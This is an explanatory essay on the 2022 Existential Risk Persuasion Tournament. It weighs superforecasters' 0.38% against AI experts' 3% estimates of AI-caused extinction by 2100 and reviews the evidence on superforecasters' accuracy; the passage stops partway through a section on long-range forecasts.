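# Whether to trust superforecasters or AI-risk experts on the probability of human extinction from AI

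## The 2022 tournament, its two groups and the question of whom to believe

Some researchers think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction, either because people use it to make weapons or because AI systems come to pursue aims that conflict with human survival. This has never happened, so no one can calculate its probability from past records, and every published figure is a judgement. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the largest forecasting tournament on threats to human survival, collected such judgements from 169 people. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) held it from June to October 2022 as a contest in both prediction and debate. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has studied forecasting skill for decades, co-founded FRI and helped run the tournament.

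The superforecasters in the tournament were generalists who had proved unusually accurate on scored questions, mostly about geopolitics and mostly with answers due within two years. The domain experts worked on particular dangers, such as AI or nuclear war. The median superforecaster put the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%.

Given that gap, a layperson who wants to know how worried to be, but cannot follow the technical arguments, must decide which group's qualifications count for more on a question about what AI will do by 2100. The AI experts know the subject, but their standing rests on publications and jobs, and no one had tested their forecasting as Tetlock had tested the superforecasters'. The superforecasters passed their tests on elections and commodity prices.

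### Who took part

The superforecasters came out of US government-funded tournaments in the 2010s, in which Tetlock and others asked volunteers to predict who would win a foreign election, how the price of gold would change, or whether protests would break out in some country. According to Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, a superforecaster in the XPT was either someone who had received the label in a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues or a top performer in later short-run tournaments run by Good Judgment Inc., a forecasting company. FRI and the company recruited them together.

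FRI selected experts less strictly. It wrote to organisations working on threats to humanity, university departments and company research labs, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. Several hundred people expressed interest. Two independent analysts reviewed their publication records and work histories, and a third settled any disagreements between the two. According to FRI's full report on the tournament, this process yielded 80 experts: 32 on AI, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear weapons, 9 on climate, and 15 generalists who study long-run risks to humanity as a whole. They ranged from well-published researchers at leading AI labs to graduate students and think-tank staff.

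The experts were volunteers, and FRI warns in its report against treating them as representative of their fields. In the year before the tournament, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working directly on existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that has long ranked AI among the gravest dangers to humanity, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The AI experts in the XPT were therefore specialists who were willing to spend months debating existential risk and may well have had a view on it beforehand.

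The tournament had 169 participants. The full report counts 80 experts, which leaves 89 superforecasters, and Williams gives the same split. A summary of the AI results that Hadshar wrote with FRI swaps the numbers, giving 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Its own table shows 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, which would be impossible if there were only 80.

### Four months of forecasting and argument

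Every participant had to answer the main questions about threats to humanity and also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions. FRI spent about six months on the definitions, because earlier estimates of "AI risk" had covered anything from minor nuisances to human extinction. The XPT defined extinction as a fall in the human population below 5,000, and a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Participants gave a probability for each by 2030, 2050 and 2100.

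Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, described the tournament's four stages in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). First, participants forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's numbers. FRI then put them into teams made up of either superforecasters or experts, with the experts' fields mixed, and asked them to revise their forecasts. Next, it merged the teams so that each included both groups, and asked for another revision. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and updated once more. At every stage participants wrote down their reasons as well as their numbers, and the text ran to more than five million words.

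FRI also needed a way to reward accuracy about the year 2100 within the participants' lifetimes. For questions beyond 2030, it used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other superforecasters and the other experts would say. Those whose predictions came closest to the others' actual forecasts scored best. FRI calls this skill intersubjective accuracy. Hadshar reports some evidence that it correlates with accuracy on short-range questions, but nobody yet knows whether it correlates with accuracy about events eighty years away.

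The tournament gave each group months of access to the other's best arguments and paid participants for being persuasive. Even so, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that neither group changed the other's views much.

### The medians

Hadshar gives the final medians for AI at all three dates. The last column divides the experts' figure by the superforecasters'.

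| AI causes... | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
| catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 |
| catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 7 |
| catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |

The expert estimates come from only 30 people for catastrophe and 29 for extinction, compared with 88 superforecasters. The ratio between the two groups' estimates was largest for the years just ahead and much smaller for the century as a whole. Some of this pattern may arise because people have little feel for the difference between tiny probabilities, such as one in a million and one in five thousand.

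The small figures warrant caution in general. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of improbable events. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) post *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed to a result from its companion survey of the public, in which people who answered in odds ("1 in so many") gave extinction risks about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An FRI employee replied that the tournament's participants were probably less open to this effect, because most of the experts already had a considered view and the superforecasters are used to probabilities. This is a plausible guess. It is safer to conclude that one group's median was well above the other's than to rely on the exact value of either.

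The experts' greater pessimism did not extend to every risk. The two groups gave almost the same probability of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids by 2100, about 0.004%. For nuclear war, the specialists gave roughly 0.5% and the superforecasters 0.07%, a relative gap about as wide as the one on AI.

Discussions of the tournament also often cite 6% and 1%, which are the median forecasts for extinction by 2100 from any cause, with all the experts pooled. Karger himself gave the correct figures for AI in the interview but later attributed these two to AI.

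### Newer figures from a different panel

The XPT closed a month before the release of ChatGPT, and its participants have not updated their forecasts since. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now gets its forecasts from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which *Introducing LEAP* describes as a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the general public. When FRI announced the panel, it had 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy, who were to answer a new set of questions roughly every month (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

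This is a broader idea of expertise than the XPT's. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) breaks down the 277 experts who answered one early round: 97 worked at policy think tanks, 63 were computer scientists, 60 were economists and 57 worked in industry. Fewer than half came from computer science or industry. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts, and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty.

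The ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, asked about an AI-caused catastrophe, defined in nearly the XPT's terms as the death, within five years, of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of the period. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports median expert forecasts of 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives forecasts under two assumptions about AI progress by 2030. If progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, the expert medians are 0.08%, 1% and 2% for the same three dates. If progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks, they are 1%, 5% and 10%.

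The 12% from 2022 and the 5% from 2026 come from different people and different exercises, a four-month debate and a survey, so the fall doesn't show that experts have become less worried. Even when told to assume rapid progress, the LEAP experts gave 10% by 2100, less than the XPT's AI experts gave with no such assumption, which suggests that much of the drop comes from who was on the panel. The newer figure does show how much "what experts think" depends on which experts are asked. In relative terms, 5% is almost exactly midway between the two XPT medians of 2.13% and 12%.

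FRI's summary of the ninth wave gives superforecasters' medians on other questions but not on catastrophe. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert said 62%, and the public said 35%. Superforecasters were therefore slightly more inclined than experts to expect serious harm from AI. If the two groups still differ as they did in 2022, they differ over the step from a serious accident or attack to the death of hundreds of millions of people. The wave's main questions did not cover extinction, so it has no figures directly comparable to the 0.38% and the 3%.

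### Deference by degrees

Deferring to someone means moving one's own probability towards theirs because of who they are, without judging their reasons. A person can defer partly or fully. Suppose a reader has a vague hunch that the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 is 1%. Moving halfway towards the AI experts' 3% gives 2%, while moving halfway towards the superforecasters' 0.38% gives 0.69%. These estimates differ almost threefold solely because of whom the reader chose to trust. A reader with no hunch has to rely entirely on the two groups and decide how much weight to give each.

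The standard treatment of this problem is *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, a 2001 paper by the philosopher Alvin Goldman. In it, a novice faces two experts who contradict each other and lacks the knowledge to check what either says. Goldman thought the novice can often do better than pick blindly. He listed five kinds of evidence the novice can use: the arguments the two experts present to him, how many other experts side with each, third parties' assessments of their competence (including degrees and professional standing), signs of interest or bias, and their track records.

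None of these is foolproof, as Goldman acknowledged. A novice who cannot assess an argument can still notice which disputant has an answer to every objection, but that may only show that the disputant is a practised debater. Agreement among many experts is useful only to the extent that they have thought for themselves, because a hundred disciples who repeat their teacher add no further evidence. Goldman thought that track records might be the best evidence, since claims a novice cannot judge when they are made can become easy to judge later. Most people don't know how astronomers work out the date of an eclipse, but they can see whether it happens on that date.

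Goldman's tests conflict in the XPT, because track record favours the superforecasters while professional standing favours the AI experts. The case also differs from the one Goldman had in mind, in which both parties claim to know the same subject. Superforecasters claim, or others claim for them, a general skill at turning evidence into probabilities rather than special knowledge of AI. Perhaps unsurprisingly, FRI declined to say which group deserves more trust, even with all the data.

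### Two tools for judging forecasters

The most common measure of a forecaster's track record is calibration, the match between the probabilities they state and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives fifty events a 10% chance each and about five happen, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level, but if fifteen happen, the forecaster was too confident that they wouldn't. Establishing calibration takes many forecasts, and the smaller the probability, the more are needed. Someone who says 0.38% expects the event to happen about once in 260 tries. Karger pointed out to Rodriguez and Harris that most of what researchers know about forecasting skill comes from questions where the right answer lay between 20% and 80%.

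The likelihood ratio is more useful when there are two rival forecasters and only a few results. It is the probability one forecaster gave to what happened, divided by the probability the other gave. The XPT asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, and AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the experts had given this outcome a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%, which is a likelihood ratio of about 3.7 in the experts' favour. On this result alone, a reader who had started at even odds on which group understood AI progress better should move to odds of 3.7 to 1 on the experts, or from 50% to about 79%. The ratio doesn't reflect the fact that both groups thought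 the event unlikely, because it only compares them with each other.

The same calculation can be done for the extinction forecasts. The superforecasters gave a 99.62% probability that AI would not cause human extinction by 2100, and the AI experts gave 97%. If AI has not caused extinction by then, the likelihood ratio will be 1.03 in the superforecasters' favour, which would move an undecided reader from 50% to a little under 51% confidence in them. Extinction would favour the experts by a ratio of about 8, but no one would be alive to use that evidence.

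## How the organisers, the press and commentators read the result

What happens by 2100 will barely show which group's extinction forecasts were better, so people who write about the tournament have had to interpret the gap between them. They have drawn four main conclusions: the AI experts are alarmist, the superforecasters know too little about AI, the truth lies somewhere between the two medians, or nobody knows. FRI's own publications support only a limited form of the fourth.

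### What FRI and Karger have said

When the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) announced the results on 10 July 2023, it described the experts and superforecasters, without ranking them, as two groups with "distinctive claims to knowledge about humanity's future". Hadshar, summarising the AI results with FRI, wrote that it is "unclear" what we can learn from the forecasts about AI risk. On this account, the answer depends on when the reader already expects advanced AI to arrive and which group the reader expects to forecast better. Hadshar found limited evidence on which group forecasts better. Superforecasters may be less prone to groupthink than specialists, but few studies have tested them on technical subjects, distant dates or unprecedented events.

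In a survey after the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI cheap and capable enough to replace all human labour, arrives by 2070. On that assumption, the median superforecaster's probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the median AI expert's rose from 2% to 6%. (The starting figures differ from the tournament's because fewer people answered, and the new question did not say that AI had to be the cause.) The experts still gave six times the superforecasters' figure when both groups made the same assumption, so settling the argument about timing would not tell a layperson which group to believe.

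FRI came closest to taking a side when it discussed intersubjective accuracy, its measure of how well participants predicted other people's forecasts. Those who did best on it tended to give lower risk estimates, and Hadshar wrote that this would justify giving their estimates more weight if the skill carries over to long-range accuracy.

Karger discussed the reasons for trusting each group in more detail when he spoke to Rodriguez and Harris in 2024. He gave the superforecasters' track record as the reason to trust them, and said the reason to trust the experts was that AI might be changing too fast for anyone outside the field to follow. Someone who thinks it takes specialist knowledge to understand large language models and the trends in their performance has a reason to defer to the experts.

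Karger explained why both medians might be wrong. People have a poor feel for tiny probabilities, so the true figure could be lower than either. Recruitment may also have distorted the samples. The most worried experts might have preferred to work on reducing the dangers rather than spend some fifty hours forecasting them, and three superforecasters told FRI that they would not take part because they thought the experts were just wrong. If the tournament lost people at both extremes, the gap between all eligible experts and all eligible superforecasters would have been wider than the one FRI measured. Karger was less concerned about the missing experts, because the XPT experts' figures resembled those from earlier expert surveys.

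Neither Karger nor the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, treated the tournament as a neutral way to decide whom to trust. Karger already had firm views about these risks, and the results did not change them much. Rodriguez had expected to side with the superforecasters, but when she saw that their numbers were lower than her own, she felt drawn to the experts instead, and she distrusted that reaction. A person with good independent evidence can reasonably lose some confidence in a source that contradicts it. But a layperson without such evidence who picks the authority after seeing the answers is only keeping the opinion they started with.

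By 2025, Karger and colleagues at FRI were arguing that the failure to converge makes more sense if participants were looking for support for what they already believed than if they were sifting the evidence methodically. On this account, participants did so more freely when the risk of being embarrassingly wrong was further in the future. The evidence they give concerns the worried side. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried others would be.

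That pattern also has a more innocent explanation. Someone who thinks that today's AI is harmless but that much more capable systems will be deadly would make ordinary short-range forecasts and extreme long-range ones. In any case, the paper does not endorse the superforecasters, since it stresses how limited even skilled forecasters are at predicting rare or unprecedented events.

### Are the experts alarmist?

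The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* (2023) appeared on the day FRI announced the results, under a line describing superforecasters as more optimistic than AI experts. It opened with the physicist Enrico Fermi, who in 1945 offered colleagues a bet on whether the first nuclear test would set fire to the atmosphere. Another physicist, Hans Bethe, had already calculated that this was almost certainly impossible. The experts' fear came to nothing, but an expert also did the calculation that dispelled it, and nobody has an equivalent calculation for AI.

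According to Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*, which summarises the article, the superforecasters accepted that AI could make other dangers worse but were less certain about the dangers specific to AI. They and the experts also differed over how society would respond.

Some readers responded to the gap by siding with the superforecasters. By mid-July 2023, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for that movement, argued that everyone should revise their view of extinction risk, because Tetlock's earlier research had shown domain experts to be poor forecasters and superforecasters to be much better. *How Likely Is A Catastrophe Or Extinction Level Event?* (2023), a blog post from 21 July, argued that superforecasters deserved more trust for the same reason, though it still counted AI as a genuine concern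 that ranked high among threats.

People who replied to the forum post doubted that Tetlock's studies had compared experts and superforecasters on equal terms, and they pointed to other forecasters with excellent records who gave much higher figures. One commenter said that people who work on AI safety owe their jobs and standing to the belief that the risk is high, and that people who overestimate the risk are more likely to enter the field. Others answered that AI developers have just as much reason to play the risk down, and that the same charge would apply to specialists in nuclear war or climate change. Selection can also lower the forecasters' figure, because a forecaster who became convinced that the risk was serious might have left forecasting to work on AI safety. Incentives are a reason to check the experts' figure, but we can't tell from them how much to lower it, if at all.

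The superforecasters' other answers also count against the idea that they had exposed a false alarm. Their 0.38% made AI the most likely cause of extinction the tournament asked about, roughly five times as likely as nuclear war. FRI also asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, and Hadshar reports that both groups gave AI the largest share each time. The superforecasters put nuclear weapons ahead of AI only once, in the survey after the tournament, when they had to divide $50 billion in a hypothetical world where nobody was yet spending anything on these risks. They thought extinction from AI much less likely than the experts did, but agreed that a little more effort would do the most good if it went to AI.

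The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people with sharply opposed views on AI. According to Karger, the worried participants put the risk by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. The two sides were much closer about the next thousand years. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives medians of 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics that AI will do humanity severe harm in that time, meaning a major fall in population, very low reported well-being or extinction. Karger concluded that much of the disagreement was about when AI would become dangerous. That goes a little too far for extinction, because the thousand-year question covers many outcomes that people would survive. But the forecasts do show that someone can give a tiny probability for this century without thinking that AI is safe.

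### Are the superforecasters out of their depth?

Scott Alexander called the tournament that month's big news in forecasting in a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten (20 July 2023, according to the archive entry *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*). He found the result uncomfortable because people who disagree with experts can sometimes say that the experts don't understand probability, but here the superforecasters, who specialise in probability, were even less worried than the experts. His main doubt was whether the participants had understood the subject. Many had probably never met the arguments about AI extinction before, and a couple of months of discussion, shared with a dozen other topics, might not have been enough to absorb them.

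Alexander considered a compromise in which a person acts on the outside estimate but keeps their private estimate unchanged. This avoids double counting. If Alexander lowered a published estimate because of the superforecasters, a reader who then averaged it with the superforecasters' estimate would count their opinion twice. The rule is sensible for commentators with views of their own, but it doesn't help a layperson who has no private estimate.

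The complaint about the superforecasters gained force in 2025, when the first questions resolved and showed that they had underestimated AI progress even more than the experts had. Dylan Matthews's *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress* (2025), published in Vox that September, faulted everyone, and the rest of its headline is that they were all wrong. Matthews began with two well-informed people who were changing their minds in opposite directions. François Chollet, who designed a well-known test of machine reasoning and was known as a sceptic, now expected human-level AI sooner. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had grown more doubtful that AI would soon learn on the job as people do. Matthews asked how someone who knew less than either could tell who was right, and called FRI's work one of the most promising approaches to the problem.

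Matthews has since moved towards the people who worried early. In *The AI People Have Been Right a Lot*, Matthews looked back after eleven years at a 2015 article that had warned effective altruists against speculation about AI, and called its mistake extremely obvious. According to Matthews, the early worriers shared an openness to the idea that AI would matter enormously, not any particular forecast. That is a good reason to take their concerns seriously, but it gives little reason to prefer 3% to 0.38%, since both numbers come from people who expected AI to become very powerful.

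Other accounts treat the resolved questions as a win for the experts. A machine-written summary on Longterm Wiki, a reference site, states that the experts were 2.5 times as accurate as the superforecasters on AI benchmarks and that AI researchers therefore deserve more weight on questions about AI. The 2.5 appears to be 24.6% divided by 9.7%, the average probabilities that the experts and the superforecasters gave to the actual results on four benchmarks. The experts' advantage is real, but it concerns how well AI systems would score on tests. From all 38 resolved questions, which cover several subjects besides AI, the Forecasting Research Institute concluded only that short-run accuracy gives "limited evidence about whose longer-term risk assessments are most credible so far". Karger had predicted in 2024 that the results would be muddled, and had called it wishful thinking to expect two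 years to show who was right.

### Is the truth in between, or does nobody know?

Many people would like a single number, sometimes for practical reasons. Rodriguez gave the example of Matt Clancy, who studied whether the benefits of scientific progress outweigh its dangers and whose results changed greatly depending on which group's forecasts he used. A middle figure looks like the natural compromise, such as the 2% chance of AI extinction by 2100 that ordinary people gave in FRI's companion survey, which falls between the superforecasters' and experts' forecasts.

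But Karger objects to splitting the difference, because the truth need not lie between the two groups' estimates. In the same survey, FRI went back to the people who had said 2% and showed them a list of eight to ten unlikely events and their actual probabilities. Their median fell to one in 30 million. The list may have artificially lowered their answers, just as the use of percentages may have raised them. Either way, an estimate that can fall by a factor of 600,000 after people see a few examples is too unstable to serve as a midpoint. At the time of the interview, FRI had not repeated the test with experts or superforecasters.

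Some critics conclude that nobody should base decisions on such numbers. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that forecasting from past frequency requires a set of similar past events, which in practice the analyst picks by intuition. For a coin toss, the choice hardly matters. For car accidents, different sets of data might change the estimate by 20%, which is good enough for an insurer. Political events are harder because each one can look unique or like another case of something common. Human extinction has no past cases, so the estimate depends almost entirely on which events the analyst chooses for comparison.

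FRI accepts much of this uncertainty but still sees value in the forecasts. Karger argues that officials who debate AI policy already rely on some estimate of the risk, usually an unstated one, and that published forecasts at least let people see where they disagree. Karger compared this with the surveys of professional forecasters that have tracked expectations of inflation and growth in the United States since the 1960s. The comparison supports recording what people think, but it doesn't make the extinction forecasts any more trustworthy because, unlike them, inflation forecasts can be checked within a year or two.

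FRI's text supports saying that "nobody knows" which group is closer to the truth about extinction. It doesn't support treating the exercise as worthless, since FRI drew firmer conclusions on other questions, such as how little the two sides persuaded each other and how highly both ranked AI as a use for extra money.

### Misquoted figures

Several wrong numbers have spread along with these readings. The most persistent is 3.9% as the AI experts' median forecast for extinction by 2100, when the correct figure is 3%. The July 2023 forum post gave 3.9% without a source, and You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* repeats it. The number may come from the forecasting site Metaculus, whose 3.99% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 appears near the experts' forecasts in Hadshar's comparison table. Nothing confirms this, and FRI had only just announced the series that includes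 Hadshar's summary when the forum post appeared, so the error may have started elsewhere.

The same guide gives the superforecasters' probability of an AI catastrophe as 2.31% instead of 2.13%, and the tournament's starting year as 2023 instead of 2022.

Karger and Hadshar, both of FRI, have also overstated the gap by describing the experts' extinction figure as about ten times the superforecasters', when it is just under eight times. Karger reached ten by rounding 0.38% down to 0.3%.

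The 6% sometimes quoted for the AI experts is their median for extinction from all causes, but it is also the figure they gave for AI alone in the first round, before any discussion. The superforecasters began at 0.5%. The experts ended at 3%, but Karger was wary of concluding that the superforecasters had persuaded them to lower their estimate, because news during those months could also have calmed the experts and the statistical test assumed that participants' forecasts were independent. The superforecasters' own figure fell by about a quarter over the same period. The gap between the groups therefore roughly halved, from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, while the ratio between their figures fell only from 12 to about 8.

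## Superforecasters' tested accuracy and whether it carries over

The most common reason for preferring the superforecasters' 0.38% is that they have passed tests of prediction that most AI experts have never taken. As an argument for deference, it runs as follows:

1. Superforecasters predict more accurately than other people on questions that researchers have scored.
2. They do so because they have a general skill at judging probabilities, not because they were lucky or knew the subject.
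3. That skill extends to rare events decades away.
4. Their estimate of AI extinction risk therefore deserves more weight than the AI experts' estimate.

Superforecasters' track record is a reason to rank them above experts only if they have beaten experts, and not just other amateurs, at forecasting.

### How researchers score a forecast

Most of the evidence is reported as Brier scores, which measure how far a probability was from what happened. In an example from *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023), a forecaster says that an event is 90% likely. If it happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. If it doesn't, the score is (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. Lower is better, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe.

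Some studies add the squared error for the event to the squared error for its absence, which doubles every score. The worst possible score is then 2, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.5.

### Tetlock's first study of experts

Long before he studied superforecasters, Tetlock spent almost twenty years collecting about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. He published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. A typical question offered three outcomes, such as whether a government would retain, lose or strengthen its position at the next election, and the expert rated the likelihood of each from 0 to 10 (Collins, *Expert Political judgment*). The experts were overconfident and had difficulty beating even simple statistical models, according to Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues in *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014).

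The study showed that experts working inside their own field struggled to outperform people from other fields. The book became famous for a cruder claim, that experts predict no better than chimps throwing darts, and Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, still puts them barely ahead of the chimps. Tetlock and colleagues deny that the study showed experts to be no better than chance.

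Tetlock called those people from other fields "dilettantes", but when the research consultancy Arb went back to the book, it found that they were experts with doctorates answering questions outside their precise area. Both they and the specialists forecast far more accurately than a group of undergraduates. The study is therefore a reason to doubt that knowing one country well improves forecasts much for someone who already has a good general knowledge of politics. It included no superforecasters, so it can't show that they beat experts. Tetlock had also promised the experts anonymity and offered no prize for winning, so they may not have been trying their hardest.

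### The Good Judgment Project

Superforecasters emerged from a tournament that began in 2011, sponsored by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence community. Five university-based groups competed to produce the most accurate probabilities on questions that the intelligence agencies had chosen, on topics such as oil prices and leadership changes in Russia and Zimbabwe. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning group, the Good Judgment Project.

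*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years of the tournament, which covered 199 questions. The project started with 2,246 volunteers, all with at least a bachelor's degree. It randomly assigned them to work alone or in teams, with or without about 45 minutes of training in probability. After the first year, the 60 best performers, roughly the top 2%, became the first superforecasters and were placed in five elite teams of twelve.

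The table gives average Brier scores from the second year, on the 0-to-2 scale, for questions open for at least a month.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Ordinary teams, with training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the first week, untrained volunteers working alone did little better than if they had answered 50% every time. The superforecasters scored 0.25, which is what someone would score on yes-or-no questions by always giving about 65% to the outcome that later occurred. By the last week, their score was equivalent to giving that outcome about 81%. The superforecasters' advantage is large and well documented, but it was measured against other educated volunteers.

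The project as a whole also beat its rivals by wide margins. Much of that lead came from the statistical formulas that combined forecasters' answers, though readers sometimes credit it to the superforecasters. By Tetlock and colleagues' account, recruiting better forecasters, training them and having them work together each brought an improvement of roughly 10%, while the formulas added another 35% over a plain average. The XPT's 0.38% is a plain median, so it didn't benefit from those formulas. But they might not have helped much, because Good Judgment Inc. reports that they generally add little to superforecasters' accuracy.

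### Did they beat the experts?

People who say superforecasters beat experts usually cite one statistic. In November 2013, David Ignatius of the Washington Post reported that the tournament's top forecasters had done about 30% better than intelligence analysts who could read intercepts and other secret material.

The nearest thing to a source for this is an unpublished study by Seth Goldstein of IARPA and colleagues. It compared the Good Judgment Project with a prediction market for intelligence analysts, in which the analysts traded on outcomes and the price served as the group's probability. Over 139 questions in 2013 and 2014, the project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the analysts' market. (Fewer than a fifth of those questions had closed when Ignatius wrote, so his figure may have come from elsewhere.)

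The main objection, from Arb's *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), is that the study combined the two groups' forecasts in different ways. The project's method gave more weight to volunteers with better records and then moved the combined probability closer to 0% or 100%. The analysts' forecasts came only from a thinly traded prediction market. When the volunteers also used a market, they did about as well as the analysts, and a simple average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse. IFP's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), by Arb's founders, Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, puts the volunteers' advantage in a fair comparison at 10%, which was not statistically significant.

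The study has two further weaknesses as a test of superforecasters against experts. Its volunteers included thousands of ordinary forecasters and only a few dozen superforecasters. We also don't know whether the analysts were experts on the questions they answered. As a commenter on Arb's review pointed out, a specialist on the Horn of Africa may have been forecasting the price of the rouble.

Good Judgment Inc. has conceded much of this. In *Comparing superforecasting and the intelligence community*, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler accept that no one has compared superforecasters and analysts on equal terms, and they admit that the company's website added to the confusion. They offer an indirect comparison instead. In the tournament's fourth year, superforecasters had their own prediction market, and its accuracy didn't differ significantly from that of the method that had beaten the analysts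 a year earlier. If both results hold across years, a market of superforecasters would probably have beaten a market of analysts. This is some evidence that aggregation doesn't explain the whole gap. But the comparison combines results from two years with different questions, and finding no significant difference between two methods doesn't show that they are equally accurate.

Arb also searched for every other study that compared forecasters with experts. It was 99% confident that good forecasters beat the general public and 95% confident that they beat simple statistical models, but it found surprisingly few comparisons with experts. Many of those were poor, either because the experts had aims other than accuracy or because there were too few experts to make a good crowd. In the best study, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. Only one study compared a crowd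 of forecasters with a crowd of experts. It covered infectious diseases, and the forecasters did about 3% better. That may understate their advantage, because the experts had all volunteered to forecast and so were probably better at it than most of their colleagues.

Warren Hatch of Good Judgment replied to Arb that most of this research didn't include superforecasters. That is a fair complaint, but it leaves the claim that superforecasters beat experts without a direct test. The results so far are consistent with anything from a tie to a modest lead for the forecasters, and they don't show the decisive win that popular accounts describe.

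### Is it a general skill?

Luck can't explain the superforecasters' results. If the top 2% had just been lucky in the first year, most would have slipped back towards the average in the second. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they instead stayed highly accurate for two years running, across hundreds of questions on many topics. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, people who reached the top 2% typically remained there. Part of their improvement in the second year came from working in elite teams, but that can't explain the first-year scores, which they earned before being selected for those teams.

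It is harder to tell whether the skill carries over to other subjects. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) examined 743 of the project's forecasters and found that the best ones reasoned well from patterns, kept an open mind, thought for longer and revised their forecasts more often. These habits could help with any subject. But the best forecasters also understood geopolitics better than the rest, and that was the subject of the questions. Superforecasters were generalists compared with a scholar of one country, but they were tested on a subject they knew something about.

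The infectious-disease study is the best evidence that the skill transfers, since experienced forecasters did about as well as specialists in a technical field. The skill must have limits, though. Leech and Yagudin observe that people without deep training in research mathematics would mostly fail to understand a forecasting question about it. In March 2022, before the XPT began, Arb thought, with only 40% confidence, that machine learning might be a field where expertise helps substantially. On the XPT's AI questions that have resolved so far, the experts have been more accurate than the superforecasters.

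### Forecasts made decades ahead

The Good Judgment Project's questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and the longest for 418. A forecast made in 2022 about the year 2100 covers 78 years, about 280 times that average.

Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, concluded in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) that we can learn very little from past exercises about the accuracy of forecasts made ten years or more ahead. Many of the old forecasts are too vague to mark right or wrong. One from 1964 was that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, with no indication of what would count as one. Most forecasters gave no probabilities. Few studies compared the forecasts with those from a simple method, which would have shown how easy the questions were. Often nobody had planned to check the forecasts,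 so the forecasters had little reason to be careful.

Muehlhauser found one encouraging sign for superforecasters in an unpublished Good Judgment Project report, which tracked how often forecasters were on the right side of 50% at different distances from a question's closing date. About 375 days before closing, ordinary forecasters did roughly no better than chance. Superforecasters did much better, and were about as accurate as they were at 125 days. In a note to the Open Philanthropy review, Muehlhauser wrote that this is at least compatible with a slow decline in accuracy over longer periods. But results from two points about 250 days apart are little evidence of how accurate forecasts about 2100 would be. Tetlock wrote in 2015 that there was no evidence that anyone could forecast politics or economics ten years out "beyond the excruciatingly obvious".

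Tetlock has since found some. As a sideline to his first study, he asked a few people in 1988 and 1997 to forecast 5, 10 and 25 years ahead, and the last of those forecasts could be checked in 2022. One set of questions was about which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, and another was about which borders would change. Tetlock and colleagues compared specialists in each subject with other well-educated professionals.

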